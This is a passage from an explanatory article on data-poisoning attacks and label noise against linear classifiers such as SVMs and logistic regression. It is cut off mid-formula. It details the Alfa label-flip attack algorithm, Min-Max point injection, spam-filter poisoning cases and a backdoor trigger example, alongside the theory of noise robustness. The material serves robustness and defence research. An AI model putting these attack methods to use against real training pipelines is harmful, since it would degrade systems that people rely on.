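# Poisoning attacks and label noise as tests of robust linear classifiers: Min-Max, Alfa, random flips and Gaussian noise

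## What does it mean to test a classifier by contaminating its training data?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. People train it on labeled examples, assuming these resemble the items it will later have to sort. Careless annotators, faulty sensors and saboteurs all break that assumption. To measure the effect, researchers deliberately contaminate a training set, train a classifier on it, and count the classifier's mistakes on uncontaminated data.

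Contamination is any corruption of the training data, random or deliberate. Data poisoning is contamination that an attacker designs to make the trained classifier worse. Much of the work on the subject concerns two simple methods, the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. Their training problems are convex, so an optimiser reliably finds the best solution, and a rise in error comes from the data rather than an unlucky training run. Simple methods are also used in practice. Gmail's spam filter included a large linear classifier in 2018, according to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a member of Google's anti-abuse staff.

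### Linear classifiers, margins and losses

Each item is a list of numbers x, its features, with a label y that is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is an offset, and predicts the sign of the score. The points with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. The margin, m = y f(x), is the true label times the score. It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the point moves further from the boundary on the correct side.

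Training looks for the w and b that give good margins. Counting mistakes directly leads to a step function that is hard to minimise, so each method puts a smoother price on a bad margin:

- An SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which reaches zero once the margin is 1 or more.
- Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), which shrinks towards zero but never gets there.

As the margin falls from 2 to −2, the hinge loss rises from 0 to 3 and the logistic loss from 0.13 to 2.13, and both keep rising without limit as the margin falls further. A point far on the wrong side therefore still affects the boundary, and its effect grows with the size of its feature values. This makes classifiers trained with either loss open to attack.

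Ordinary training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the weights:

(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ ℓ(mᵢ)

Here ℓ is either loss, n is the number of training points, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The ‖w‖² term, called the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. Papers on SVMs often write ½‖w‖² + C Σ ℓ(mᵢ) instead, which is equivalent when C = 1/(λn).

An example with one feature and four points can be checked by hand. The points at −2 and −1 have label −1, the points at 1 and 2 have label +1, and λ = 0.1. The SVM solution is w = 1 and b = 0, so f(x) = x and the boundary lies at 0. The margins are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so every hinge loss is zero and the objective equals the penalty, 0.05. Flipping the label of the point at 2 raises the objective for f(x) = x to 0.80, because that point now has a loss of 3. The best solution is now w = 0 and b = −1, with an objective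 of 0.50. This classifier predicts −1 everywhere and misclassifies half of the points under their original labels.

### The test procedure

A researcher splits a clean dataset into a training part and a test part, contaminates only the training part, trains a classifier on it, and measures the share of test points that the classifier gets wrong. A second classifier, trained on the uncontaminated data, supplies the baseline. The test part has to stay clean because otherwise the score would mix the classifier's errors with errors in the test labels. If 10% of the test labels were false, a perfect classifier would appear to be wrong 10% of the time. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses "risk" for error against the truth and "disagreement rate" for error against labels that may be corrupt.

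Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran a simple version of the test on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They took 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each, then gave a random 5, 10 or 20% of the training images a wrong label and left the test images unchanged. With 20% of the MNIST training images mislabeled, the error of logistic regression rose from 10.0% to 17.0% and that of a linear SVM from 16.0% to 21.0%. Both datasets have ten classes, so a false label is one of nine possible wrong labels, rather than the opposite sign as in binary classification.

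The study used a single random seed. On Fashion-MNIST, the SVM lost 6.6 points of accuracy with 10% false labels but only 6.0 points with 20%, a difference that probably reflects chance. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, averaged their results on real data over 60 repetitions, which makes small differences easier to trust. Their test sets held equal numbers of both classes, so an error of 50% meant that the classifier did no better than random guessing. An error well above 50% would be a poor result for the attacker, because anyone could get a useful classifier by reversing the predictions.

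Average error on clean data measures one kind of harm. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides poisoning attacks into three kinds. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error on test data in general. A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify particular test items. A backdoor attack teaches the model to give the attacker's answer whenever an input contains a chosen pattern. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies indiscriminate attacks under "availability" because they can leave a system too inaccurate to use.

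The clean-data test can miss a backdoor almost completely. Khan and Abusaqer also stamped a small white square on some of the MNIST training images and relabelled those images as zeros. Accuracy on clean test images never changed by much more than one percentage point, yet the trained models classified more than 98% of the stamped test images as zeros. A good score on clean data after contamination is therefore evidence only about indiscriminate attacks. Random flips, Gaussian noise, Alfa and Min-Max are all indiscriminate attacks as researchers use them on linear classifiers.

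### Four contaminations

Random label flips reverse the labels of randomly chosen training points. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) classes them among the attacks that someone can carry out without access to the training procedure.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every feature value and leaves the labels unchanged. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and its standard deviation σ sets how far the points scatter.

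Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's Alfa attack searches for the set of labels that would harm an SVM most if flipped. An exact search is infeasible, so Alfa solves a relaxed version of the problem.

Min-Max adds new points to the training data and leaves the existing ones unchanged. It chooses the new points one at a time, each time picking the permitted point on which the current model has the highest loss. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced the method, and the same three researchers later strengthened it.

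| | Changes labels | Changes features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random label flips | Gaussian noise |
| Chosen by an attacker | Alfa | Min-Max, which sets the features and the label of each added point |

The rows differ roughly as noise and poisoning do in Diochnos's distinction. A poisoner chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a set limit, whereas under noise nobody chooses the examples or fixes their number in advance. In the textbook model of random noise, each label flips independently with some probability η below one half. Experimenters usually fix the number of flips instead and leave only the selection to chance. Random flips and Alfa are then allowed the same number of flips, so the gap between them measures how much the attacker gains by choosing the labels well.

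It also matters, at least in theory, whether the contamination changes only labels or whole examples. With random label noise, a learner that minimises its number of mistakes can still succeed at any noise rate η below one half, given enough data and a class of models that contains the true rule. Learning is much harder when an adversary may replace whole examples, features included, even if those examples are chosen at random. Diochnos presents a classic result by Kearns and Li that no learner can guarantee a test error below 5% once the rate of such replacements reaches about 4.8%. Neither result predicts how an SVM will do on a given dataset, because both concern the worst possible distribution of data and an SVM minimises the hinge loss rather than the number of mistakes.

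### How bad data gets in

Training data can be mislabelled without an attacker. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of data annotation, reports errors in up to 10% of the samples in well-known benchmark datasets, and notes that annotation often pays badly and that some workers disengage or submit low-effort answers. Random flips are a crude model of this carelessness, because a tired annotator presumably makes more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones.

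The best-documented deliberate contamination is of spam filters, many of which learn from their users' reports. Bursztein describes spammers who reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the decision boundary of Gmail's filter, with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. An attacker can also leave the labels correct and change the content of the messages. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an adversary with access to 1% of the training messages could make the filter SpamBayes useless. The attacker fills spam with words from legitimate mail, and the filter then starts to flag legitimate mail (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*).

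People whom a system asks for help can also contaminate its training data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, mention PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that invited users to check its verdicts and could then learn from their replies. They also mention that the administrators of websites that hire workers for spam campaigns can pollute the data researchers use to train detectors against those sites. Crowdsourced labels carry a similar risk. In an experiment in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), 38 workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents on a scale from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error of the combined ratings reached 93.69 under one aggregation method.

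The appropriate model of contamination depends on how the training data gets corrupted. A label flip represents an annotator mislabeling an item that was going into the training set anyway. A spammer who sends a message and then marks it as legitimate adds a new point. Steinhardt and colleagues let their attacker add points but not alter existing ones, reasoning that systems constantly take in new reviews, feedback and claims, whereas changing stored data would require a break-in.

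### What the attacker knows

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker has the clean training data and knows the defender's full algorithm. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) assumes that the attacker also has the test set, which the defender does not see. Random flips and Gaussian noise require none of this information.

The researchers know that few real attackers could match that. Their argument for assuming such an attacker anyway comes from computer security, where engineers consider relying on secrecy poor practice, partly because a determined attacker can often reconstruct how a system works. Koh and colleagues have a further reason to assume that the attacker knows the test set. Someone who wants a fake-news classifier to pass every page from a certain website has in effect chosen the test set, while the defender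 may not know the attacker's goal. This argument is weaker for an indiscriminate attack, where the test data are a fresh sample from the usual source and nobody would normally have them in advance.

An attacker with less information can still use a transfer attack, which Cinà and colleagues describe. The attacker gathers similar data, trains a substitute model, computes the poison against it and then uses that poison on the real target. A test that assumes full knowledge therefore gives a pessimistic estimate of what such an attacker could do, but not the true worst case, because the attacks that researchers can compute are approximations and someone may find a better one. Although a large rise in error proves that a classifier is vulnerable, a small rise shows only that this attack failed. Steinhardt and colleagues stress that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless.

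### The attacker's problem

Write D for the clean training set, D′ for the contaminated one, and θ for the pair (w, b). The attacker wants to

choose D′ from the sets that the budget allows, so as to maximise Error(θ̂(D′)) on clean test data,

where θ̂(D′) is the θ that minimises (λ/2)‖w‖² + the average of ℓ(y f(x)) over D′.

The attacker's problem is bilevel because its objective depends on the solution to the learner's optimisation problem. The attacker seeks a high loss while the learner seeks a low one, and the attacker can act only through data that the learner will then fit as well as it can.

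Finding the most harmful D′ is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. To score a single candidate, the attacker has to train a classifier on it, and there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels to flip out of 300. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search of that size while developing Alfa and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. The attacker also cannot simply rank the labels by how much harm each flip would do now and flip the top 20, because any one flip may move the boundary and so change how much harm the next one would do.

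Added points avoid the counting problem, since their features can vary continuously and the attacker can follow a gradient. In *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio (2012) moved poisoned points step by step in the direction that raised the error on held-out data. The error surface has many local maxima, so this method reaches a good one that may not be the highest. Practical attacks therefore solve an easier problem instead of the full one. Alfa, for example, uses the loss on the original training data and needs no test set.

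### Budgets

Every attack needs a limit, or the attacker could replace the whole dataset. In a label-flip attack, the attacker can flip at most L of the n training labels. Alfa's formulation also allows some flips to count more than others toward this limit, though its original experiments count each flip as 1. In an attack that adds points, the limit is a fraction ε, and the attacker adds εn points to n clean ones.

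The same nominal percentage produces a larger share of bad points when labels are flipped than when points are added. Flipping L labels leaves n − L good points and creates L bad ones, so the bad share is L/n. Adding εn bad points leaves all n good points in place, so the bad share is ε/(1 + ε), which is 2.9% for ε = 0.03 and 23.1% for ε = 0.3. With 1,000 training points and a nominal 30%, both methods produce 300 bad points, but 700 good points remain after flipping and 1,000 after adding. To match the bad share from flipping a fraction p of the labels, an attacker has to add ε = p/(1 − p), so flipping 20% corresponds to adding 25%.

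In the four-point example, a false point does far less damage when the true point stays in the data. Flipping the label of the point at 2 left a classifier that always answered −1. If the attacker instead keeps all four points and adds a fifth, also at 2, with the label −1, the SVM solution becomes w = 2/3 and b = −1/3. The boundary moves from 0 to 0.5, and all four original points remain on the correct side.

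Two attacks that contaminate the same share of the training data are still not equivalent. Alfa is limited to the feature values already in the dataset, whereas Min-Max can place a point anywhere in the feasible set, which contains the points that the learner's input rules and outlier filters would accept. NIST notes that simple label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned samples to degrade a model's overall performance. The shares tested in the literature differ accordingly. The Alfa experiments flip up to 30% of the labels, while Koh and colleagues add at most 3% poisoned points because real attackers may control only a small part of the data.

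The strength of Gaussian noise can't be reported as a fraction of contaminated points, because the noise moves every point a little. It is reported as the standard deviation σ, which is meaningful only relative to the scale of the features. Noise with σ = 1 would obscure an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, but would hardly affect a feature whose values run into the thousands.

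## How do random label flips and Gaussian feature noise affect linear classifiers?

Random noise harms a classifier in two ways. It changes the average objective that training minimises, and it adds chance variation, because one random set of label flips may do more harm than another. More data reduces the chance variation but not the change in the objective. Most of the theory therefore concerns the average objective, while experiments on small datasets measure both effects together.

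### Symmetric and class-dependent flips

Symmetric noise, the textbook model described earlier, flips each training label with the same probability ρ < 1/2. Under class-dependent noise, positive labels flip with probability ρ₊ and negative labels with probability ρ₋. A fraud dataset might fit this model, since investigators overlook many frauds but rarely accuse an honest customer. In the most general model, the flip probability depends on the features, so hard cases can have more false labels than easy ones.

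Suppose a classifier has error R on clean data. A point that it gets right counts as a mistake when its label flips, and a point that it gets wrong counts as correct. The expected error against symmetrically flipped labels is therefore

(1 − ρ)R + ρ(1 − R) = (1 − 2ρ)R + ρ.

At ρ = 0.2, a classifier with a true error of 5% appears to have an error of 23%, and one with a true error of 10% appears to have an error of 26%. The better classifier still has the lower error, so a learner that minimised mistakes would still choose it. But the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3, and the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples to detect it. That factor is 2.8 at ρ = 0.2 and 25 at ρ = 0.4.

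With class-dependent noise, the noisy error weights mistakes on truly positive examples by 1 − 2ρ₊ and mistakes on truly negative examples by 1 − 2ρ₋. If ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0, a missed positive counts a fifth as much as a false positive. The classifier that minimises the noisy error then predicts +1 only where the true probability of a positive exceeds 83%, instead of 50%.

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a training method noise tolerant if the classifiers it learns from noisy and clean labels are equally accurate on clean data. They prove that minimising the number of mistakes is tolerant to symmetric noise, and also to feature-dependent noise if some classifier in the class makes no mistakes on clean data. Without such a classifier, the guarantee fails. In their counterexample, the true boundary is a curve, and the best straight line gets two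 of 16 points wrong. When the labels of three of the points it classifies correctly are flipped with probability 0.4, a line that makes four mistakes on clean data has a lower error on the noisy labels than the best line does.

### Why the hinge and logistic losses lose this protection

SVMs and logistic regression minimise a convex loss instead of the number of mistakes. Take one point with margin m under its true label. A flip changes its margin to −m, so its expected loss is (1 − ρ)ℓ(m) + ρℓ(−m). The logistic loss satisfies ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, and the expected loss simplifies to

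ℓ(m) + ρm.

The clean loss falls as the margin m grows, but the extra term ρm rises. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the margin with the lowest total loss, m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.20 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.85 at ρ = 0.3.

For the hinge loss the same calculation gives three straight pieces:

- (1 − ρ)(1 − m) when m ≤ −1
- 1 − (1 − 2ρ)m when −1 ≤ m ≤ 1
- ρ(1 + m) when m ≥ 1

The expected loss is lowest at m = 1, where it equals 2ρ, and each unit of margin beyond that adds ρ. At ρ = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.2 for a point with margin 1, 1.0 for a point on the boundary, and 1.1 for a correctly classified point with margin 10. Training can therefore lower the noisy objective by moving the boundary towards points that it had classified correctly by a wide margin.

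None of this would matter if the classifier could score each point independently, since it could then give every point the positive margin with the lowest loss and keep all its predictions. But a linear classifier's score grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so a weight vector that gives nearby points a comfortable margin gives distant points a very large one.

Manwani and Sastry show the conflict with three points on a line: 5 and 10 with label −1, and 11 with label +1. The SVM without a penalty separates them on clean labels. At ρ = 0.3, the expected hinge loss is smallest at w = 1/3 and b = −8/3, which puts the boundary at 8 and misclassifies the point at 10. This classifier's average loss is 0.822, while no classifier with its boundary between 10 and 11 gets below 0.84. Separating 10 from 11 clearly requires a large w, which also gives the point at 5 a large margin and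 therefore a large loss when its label is flipped. Logistic regression also misclassifies the point at 10 in a version of the example that fixes w at 1 and fits only b.

The squared loss, (f(x) − y)², is also convex, but it tolerates symmetric noise. Its expected value under flips is f² − 2(1 − 2ρ)yf + 1, so the noise only scales down the correlation between features and labels. The best w and b are both multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, so no prediction changes sign. Manwani and Sastry also show that this tolerance can fail when the flip probability varies between points. They place 36 points on a circle, separable by a line through the centre, and flip the labels of 12 with probability 0.4 and the rest never. Least squares then misclassifies four points.

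### Long and Servedio's worst case

A much stronger negative result comes from the study of boosting methods, which build a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules. This is a linear classifier whose features are the rules' outputs. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) consider every loss that is smooth, convex and non-increasing, slopes downwards at m = 0 and tends to zero for large margins. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and one half, they construct a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly but on which minimising the noisy loss yields an error of 50%. The result covers the logistic loss but not the hinge loss, which has a corner at m = 1.

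The dataset has two features and four points, all with label +1:

- one point at (1, 0), far from the correct boundary;
- one point at (γ, 5γ), for a small number γ;
- two points at (γ, −γ).

The weights (1, 0) classify all four points correctly. But the first weight has to be large to give the three nearby points a reasonable margin, and the flipped copies of the distant point then incur a very high loss. Training can avoid that loss by shrinking the first weight and using the second feature instead. The point at (γ, 5γ) increases the second weight, and it outweighs the two points at (γ, −γ) because its second coordinate is five times as large, so both of those points end up misclassified.

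The same thing happens with the hinge loss, although the theorem does not cover it. With γ = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and no penalty or offset, the weights (20, 0) give every point a margin of at least 1 and have an expected loss of 0.675. The optimal weights, (1, 3.8), have a lower expected loss of 0.656 but misclassify the point (0.05, −0.05), giving it a score of −0.14.

Long and Servedio prove that neither stopping training early nor limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values prevents the failure. They also ran three boosting methods on 100 larger datasets of the same design, each with 4,000 examples, 21 binary features and 10% label noise. The false labels alone would account for a training error of about 10%, but the average was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost.

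AdaBoost probably came last because it uses the exponential loss, exp(−m), where m is the margin. At a margin of −10, the logistic loss is about 10 and the exponential loss is about 22,000, so a few flipped points with large negative margins can dominate the objective. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) gives this explanation for why LogitBoost is more robust than AdaBoost.

### Why ordinary data behave better

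In their theorem, Long and Servedio fix the loss and the noise rate first and then design the data, making γ as small as the failure requires. The result therefore doesn't imply that a given dataset is close to the worst case. The construction needs a few points with margins many times larger than the rest, and these must lie in a different direction from the one that separates the other points.

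Many datasets have more symmetry. If the two classes are equally large Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the expected logistic loss under symmetric flips still has its minimum at the same boundary. Noise on one side of the correct direction balances noise on the other, so only the length of w changes. The four-point example from the previous section works the same way if the dataset has many copies of the points at −2, −1, 1 and 2, with λ still 0.1. Flipping every copy of the point at 2, a quarter of all labels, makes the SVM predict −1 everywhere. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random instead changes the solution from f(x) = x to f(x) = x/2, which keeps the boundary at 0.

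The two-dimensional construction also depends on leaving out the offset b. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) note that with an offset the example has a trivial solution, because all its labels are positive and a classifier can always predict +1. But adding the mirror image −x of each point, with label −1, makes b = 0 optimal again and restores the failure even when an offset is allowed.

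The L2 penalty offers more protection. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that an SVM without an offset becomes immune to symmetric noise once λ is at least R², where R is the length of the longest feature vector. Such a strong penalty keeps every margin between −1 and 1, where the noisy hinge loss is the straight line 1 − (1 − 2ρ)m. Noise then changes only the slope of that line, and the solution is

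w = ((1 − 2ρ)/λ) × the average of yx over the clean data.

In the example with γ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, setting λ = 1 gives w = (0.23, 0.03), which classifies all four points correctly. A similar result holds in the limit for other smooth convex losses, including the logistic loss.

The strong penalty that gives this immunity can lower accuracy on clean data, because the SVM then only compares each item with the average of each class and ignores how the features vary within a class. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, construct separable data on which this rule misclassifies half the points even without noise. They add that it does reasonably well on natural data, where it resembles a simple model that treats each class as a round Gaussian cloud. A moderate λ loses less accuracy on clean data, but the proof no longer applies.

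Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the failure comes from the linear model rather than the convex loss. Their boosting algorithm can train decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other kinds of model. On Long and Servedio's data, all of these learn the correct predictions at any noise rate, but the algorithm can still fail when the model is linear. This fits the calculation above, in which the harm came from forcing all points to share one set of weights. The result helps only people who can use a richer model, which needs more data.

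### Measurements with random flips

Manwani and Sastry tested four losses on Iris, a small dataset with four measurements per flower. The task was to tell one species from the other two. They trained on the whole dataset with flipped labels, tested on the same flowers with the original labels, and averaged the error over ten draws of the noise. The table gives this average in percent.

| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
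|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mistakes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Hinge (SVM) | 1.3 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 16.3 |
| Logistic | 1.3 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| Squared | 7.3 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.9 |

The squared loss was stable, as the theory predicts, but it started with a higher error than logistic regression and only matched it at 30% noise. The SVM's error rose most. It was trained with C = 1,000, which is almost no regularization, so these figures probably overstate the harm to an SVM with a well-chosen λ. The SVM's error also depended on where the noise was. When the flip probability varied from 15% to 30% across four regions of the feature space, the error was 10.3% with one assignment of rates to regions and 17.5% with the reverse.

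Van Rooyen and colleagues ran 125 trials per setting, also with almost no penalty. On Iris, the hinge loss had an error of 1% at ρ = 0.1, 6% at 0.2 and 17% at 0.3. On a housing dataset, the error rose more slowly, from 5% without noise to 6% at ρ = 0.2, 8% at 0.3 and 14% at 0.4. Two other datasets were far more sensitive, with errors of 19% and 21% at ρ = 0.2, so the same noise rate can be nearly harmless or quite damaging depending on the data.

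Part of that difference is probably chance variation. Without a regularization penalty, a linear model with many features and few training points will fit the false labels. The standard deviations in these experiments are often as large as the average damage. On Iris at ρ = 0.3, van Rooyen and colleagues found a mean error of 17% with a standard deviation of 20 points, so some runs were almost unaffected while others had error rates close to guessing.

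Khan and Abusaqer measured a rise of five to seven points on MNIST with 20% false labels, which is within the same range. Random flips are also the baseline in tests of Alfa, where Xiao and colleagues found that an SVM's error barely reached 30% when they flipped 20% of the labels at random.

Random false labels follow no consistent pattern, which makes them comparatively easy to find. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) compares two methods of removing them on eight datasets. The better method, paired with a linear SVM, cut the share of false labels from 20% to 2.5% on average and kept 87% of the correctly labeled points. When the share started at 40%, the method cut it to 13.6%.

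*Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) draws a more pessimistic conclusion. It cites Manwani and Sastry for the view that SVMs are not robust to uniform label noise, and a report that linear SVMs degrade significantly when only 5% of labels are flipped. The first claim is correct as a statement about guarantees, but a counterexample with three data points does not show how much accuracy an SVM will lose on a particular dataset. Measured losses range from one or two percentage points to more than twenty.

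### Gaussian noise on every row

Gaussian feature noise changes x to x + σz, where the entries of z are independent standard normal numbers. An experimenter can apply the noise to every row of the training data or only to a fraction q of the rows. The score becomes f(x) + σ w·z, and the added term is a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation s = σ‖w‖.

With the squared loss, the cross term averages to zero and the expected loss on a point is

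(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

The noise adds an L2 (ridge) penalty, which raises λ in the training objective by 2σ². Mild noise on every row therefore acts as regularisation and can lower the test error if the original λ was too small. The equality holds on average over many draws of the noise. An experiment draws the noise only once for each row, so the result is close to the average only when there are many more rows than features.

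The hinge loss has a closed form too. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ for its density. A point with clean margin m has expected loss

(1 − m) Φ((1 − m)/s) + s φ((1 − m)/s).

This is a hinge loss with a rounded corner. At s = 1, the expected loss rises from 0 to 0.40 for a point with m = 1 and from 0 to 0.008 for a point with m = 3, while it stays at almost exactly 3 for a point with m = −2. The noise therefore acts mainly on points near the corner. The expected loss always rises with s, and so with ‖w‖, which means the noise penalizes large weights here as well. For the logistic loss and small σ, the added term is approximately (σ²‖w‖²/2) p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the boundary and 0.018 at m = 4.

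An SVM's solution depends directly on the points with margins of at most 1, which may be few, so noise in those points averages out less well. In *Robust support vector model based on bounded asymmetric elastic net loss*, Du and Yang (2026) cite earlier work for a similar explanation, that noise near the boundary disrupts the hinge-loss solution. They report that an SVM with a bounded loss, which cannot exceed a fixed limit, outperformed classical SVMs on artificial and benchmark datasets, especially when the data were noisy.

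The effect of a given σ also depends on the features' relative scales. Suppose two independent features are equally informative. The first has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the second has means and a standard deviation one tenth as large. With plenty of clean data, logistic regression has an error of 7.9%. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to both features in the training data affects the second much more, so the model gives it far too little weight. The error on clean test data rises to 14.8%, close to the 15.9% that the first feature achieves alone. If the experimenter rescales the second feature to match the first before adding the noise, both weights shrink equally and the error stays at 7.9%.

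### Large noise on a few rows

When σ is large and only a fraction q of the rows receives noise, those rows become outliers. On average, they still add a penalty on ‖w‖. The penalty is qσ²‖w‖² for the squared loss and about 0.4qσ‖w‖ for the hinge loss once the noise dominates the margins. With 5% of rows noisy and σ = 10, these penalties are 5‖w‖² and 0.2‖w‖, respectively. Although symmetric label flips do not shift its decision boundary on average, least squares is therefore more sensitive than the hinge loss to extreme feature values. In the two-feature example without rescaling, this feature noise raises the expected-case error of least squares from 7.9% to 15.6%.

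Noisy features do less harm than a false label on the same row. A flipped label pulls the boundary in the wrong direction, while a correctly labelled row with noisy features still pushes the boundary towards a larger clean margin on average. Under the hinge loss, large noise reduces that push to about half its normal strength.

The remaining effect is the chance pull of the individual outliers, which have no common direction. With d features, each noise vector has a length of about σ√d. The sum of k such vectors has a length of about σ√(dk) because most of their components cancel, whereas k vectors of the same length pointing the same way would add up to kσ√d. With 25 noisy rows, the random pull is about a fifth of what an attacker could achieve by aligning the same displacements.

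## How does the Alfa attack choose which labels to flip?

Random flips do limited harm because many of them push the boundary in opposing directions and cancel out. An attacker who can choose which labels to flip will pick flips that push it in the same direction. Alfa (Adversarial Label Flip Attack) approximates the most harmful such choice. Xiao and colleagues designed it for SVMs in 2012, and researchers still test defences with it, for example in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025).

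### One objective in place of two

Let f₀ be the classifier trained on the clean data and f′ the one trained on the contaminated set D′. Alfa looks for flipped labels that f₀ fits badly and f′ fits well. A classifier that fits these labels well is probably very different from f₀, so it should do badly on the original labels and on test data from the same source.

Write T(D′, f) for the training objective of a classifier f on D′, meaning the penalty on the weights plus the average loss. Alfa's problem is to

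minimise T(D′, f′) − T(D′, f₀) over all D′ with at most L flipped labels.

In the four-point example from the first section, flipping the label of the point at 2 raised the objective of f₀(x) = x to 0.80, and retraining lowered the objective to 0.50, a difference of −0.30. This difference is zero when no labels are flipped, and it can't be positive because f′ has the lowest training objective of all classifiers on D′.

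The attacker and the learner have opposing objectives in the original bilevel problem, but in Alfa's version a low T(D′, f′) serves both. A search can therefore vary the labels and the classifier together to minimise a single quantity, T(D′, f) − T(D′, f₀). For whatever labels the search selects, the f that minimises this quantity is the classifier the learner would train on them.

The drawback is that the formula no longer contains the attacker's actual goal. Both of its terms measure loss on the contaminated labels, and neither directly rewards mistakes on the original ones. Xiao and colleagues, in a later paper with Biggio, present this objective as an alternative way to pose the search for the labels that most increase the loss on the original data. The two problems can have different solutions, as a four-point example below shows.

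### The algorithm

Alfa lists every training point twice, once with its own label and once with the opposite one. A variable qᵢ selects between the copies: qᵢ = 0 keeps the label of point i and qᵢ = 1 flips it. Let aᵢ = yᵢ f₀(xᵢ) be the point's clean margin and mᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ) its margin under a new classifier f, both measured with the original label. A flip reverses the sign of a margin, so the objective becomes

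(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ [(1 − qᵢ)(ℓ(mᵢ) − ℓ(aᵢ)) + qᵢ(ℓ(−mᵢ) − ℓ(−aᵢ))].

This leaves out the penalty on the weights of f₀, which is constant. Under the budget, the qᵢ must add up to at most L.

If every qᵢ has to be 0 or 1, this is an integer program, a kind of problem that is NP-hard in general. Alfa lets qᵢ take any value from 0 to 1, as if a label could be 30% flipped, and then alternates between two problems that standard software solves quickly:

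1. Train f₀ on the clean data and record the loss of each point under both labels.
2. Set the new classifier's losses to zero for both copies of every point, as a placeholder.
3. Hold the new losses fixed and find the best q. This is a linear program.
4. Hold q fixed and train a weighted SVM. A point with qᵢ = 0.3 enters with weight 0.7 under its own label and 0.3 under the opposite one. Record the new losses.
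5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the solution settles.
6. Flip the labels with the largest qᵢ, up to the budget.

Steps 3 and 4 minimise the same objective over different sets of variables, so the objective never rises once the first pass has produced a real classifier. The search stops when neither step alone can improve the solution, although changing the labels and the classifier together might still improve it. In the 2012 experiments, the search usually took 5 to 10 passes, and it took about three seconds on a training set of 300 points.

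### The linear program is a sort

In step 3, only the terms containing qᵢ matter. Collecting them gives each point a coefficient, up to the common factor 1/n:

kᵢ = [ℓ(−mᵢ) − ℓ(mᵢ)] − [ℓ(−aᵢ) − ℓ(aᵢ)].

The first bracket is the extra loss that a flip would cause under the new classifier, and the second is the extra loss it would cause under f₀. A strongly negative kᵢ means that flipping the point's label adds much more loss under f₀ than under the new classifier.

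The linear program minimises Σ kᵢqᵢ. When every flip uses the same amount of budget, each unit of budget reduces this sum most at the point with the lowest kᵢ. The solution is therefore to sort the points by kᵢ and set qᵢ = 1 for the L lowest, leaving out any with positive kᵢ. Splitting budget between two points never gives a lower sum than putting all of it on the one with the lower kᵢ.

With equal costs and a whole-number budget, the relaxation does not change the optimum of this step. The sort selects whole flips, so training the weighted SVM in step 4 is the same as training an ordinary SVM on the flipped labels. If some flips cost more than others, the attacker sorts by kᵢ divided by the cost of the flip, and at most one label is partly flipped.

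For the hinge loss, the bracket ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) equals 2m when m is between −1 and 1, m + 1 above that range and m − 1 below it. A change in margin within that range therefore changes the bracket twice as much as an equal change outside it. For example, a fall in margin from 0.5 to −0.5 gives kᵢ = −2, the same as a fall from 4 to 2.

### The version for logistic regression

The logistic loss satisfies ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, so each bracket is simply a margin and the coefficient becomes

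kᵢ = mᵢ − aᵢ,

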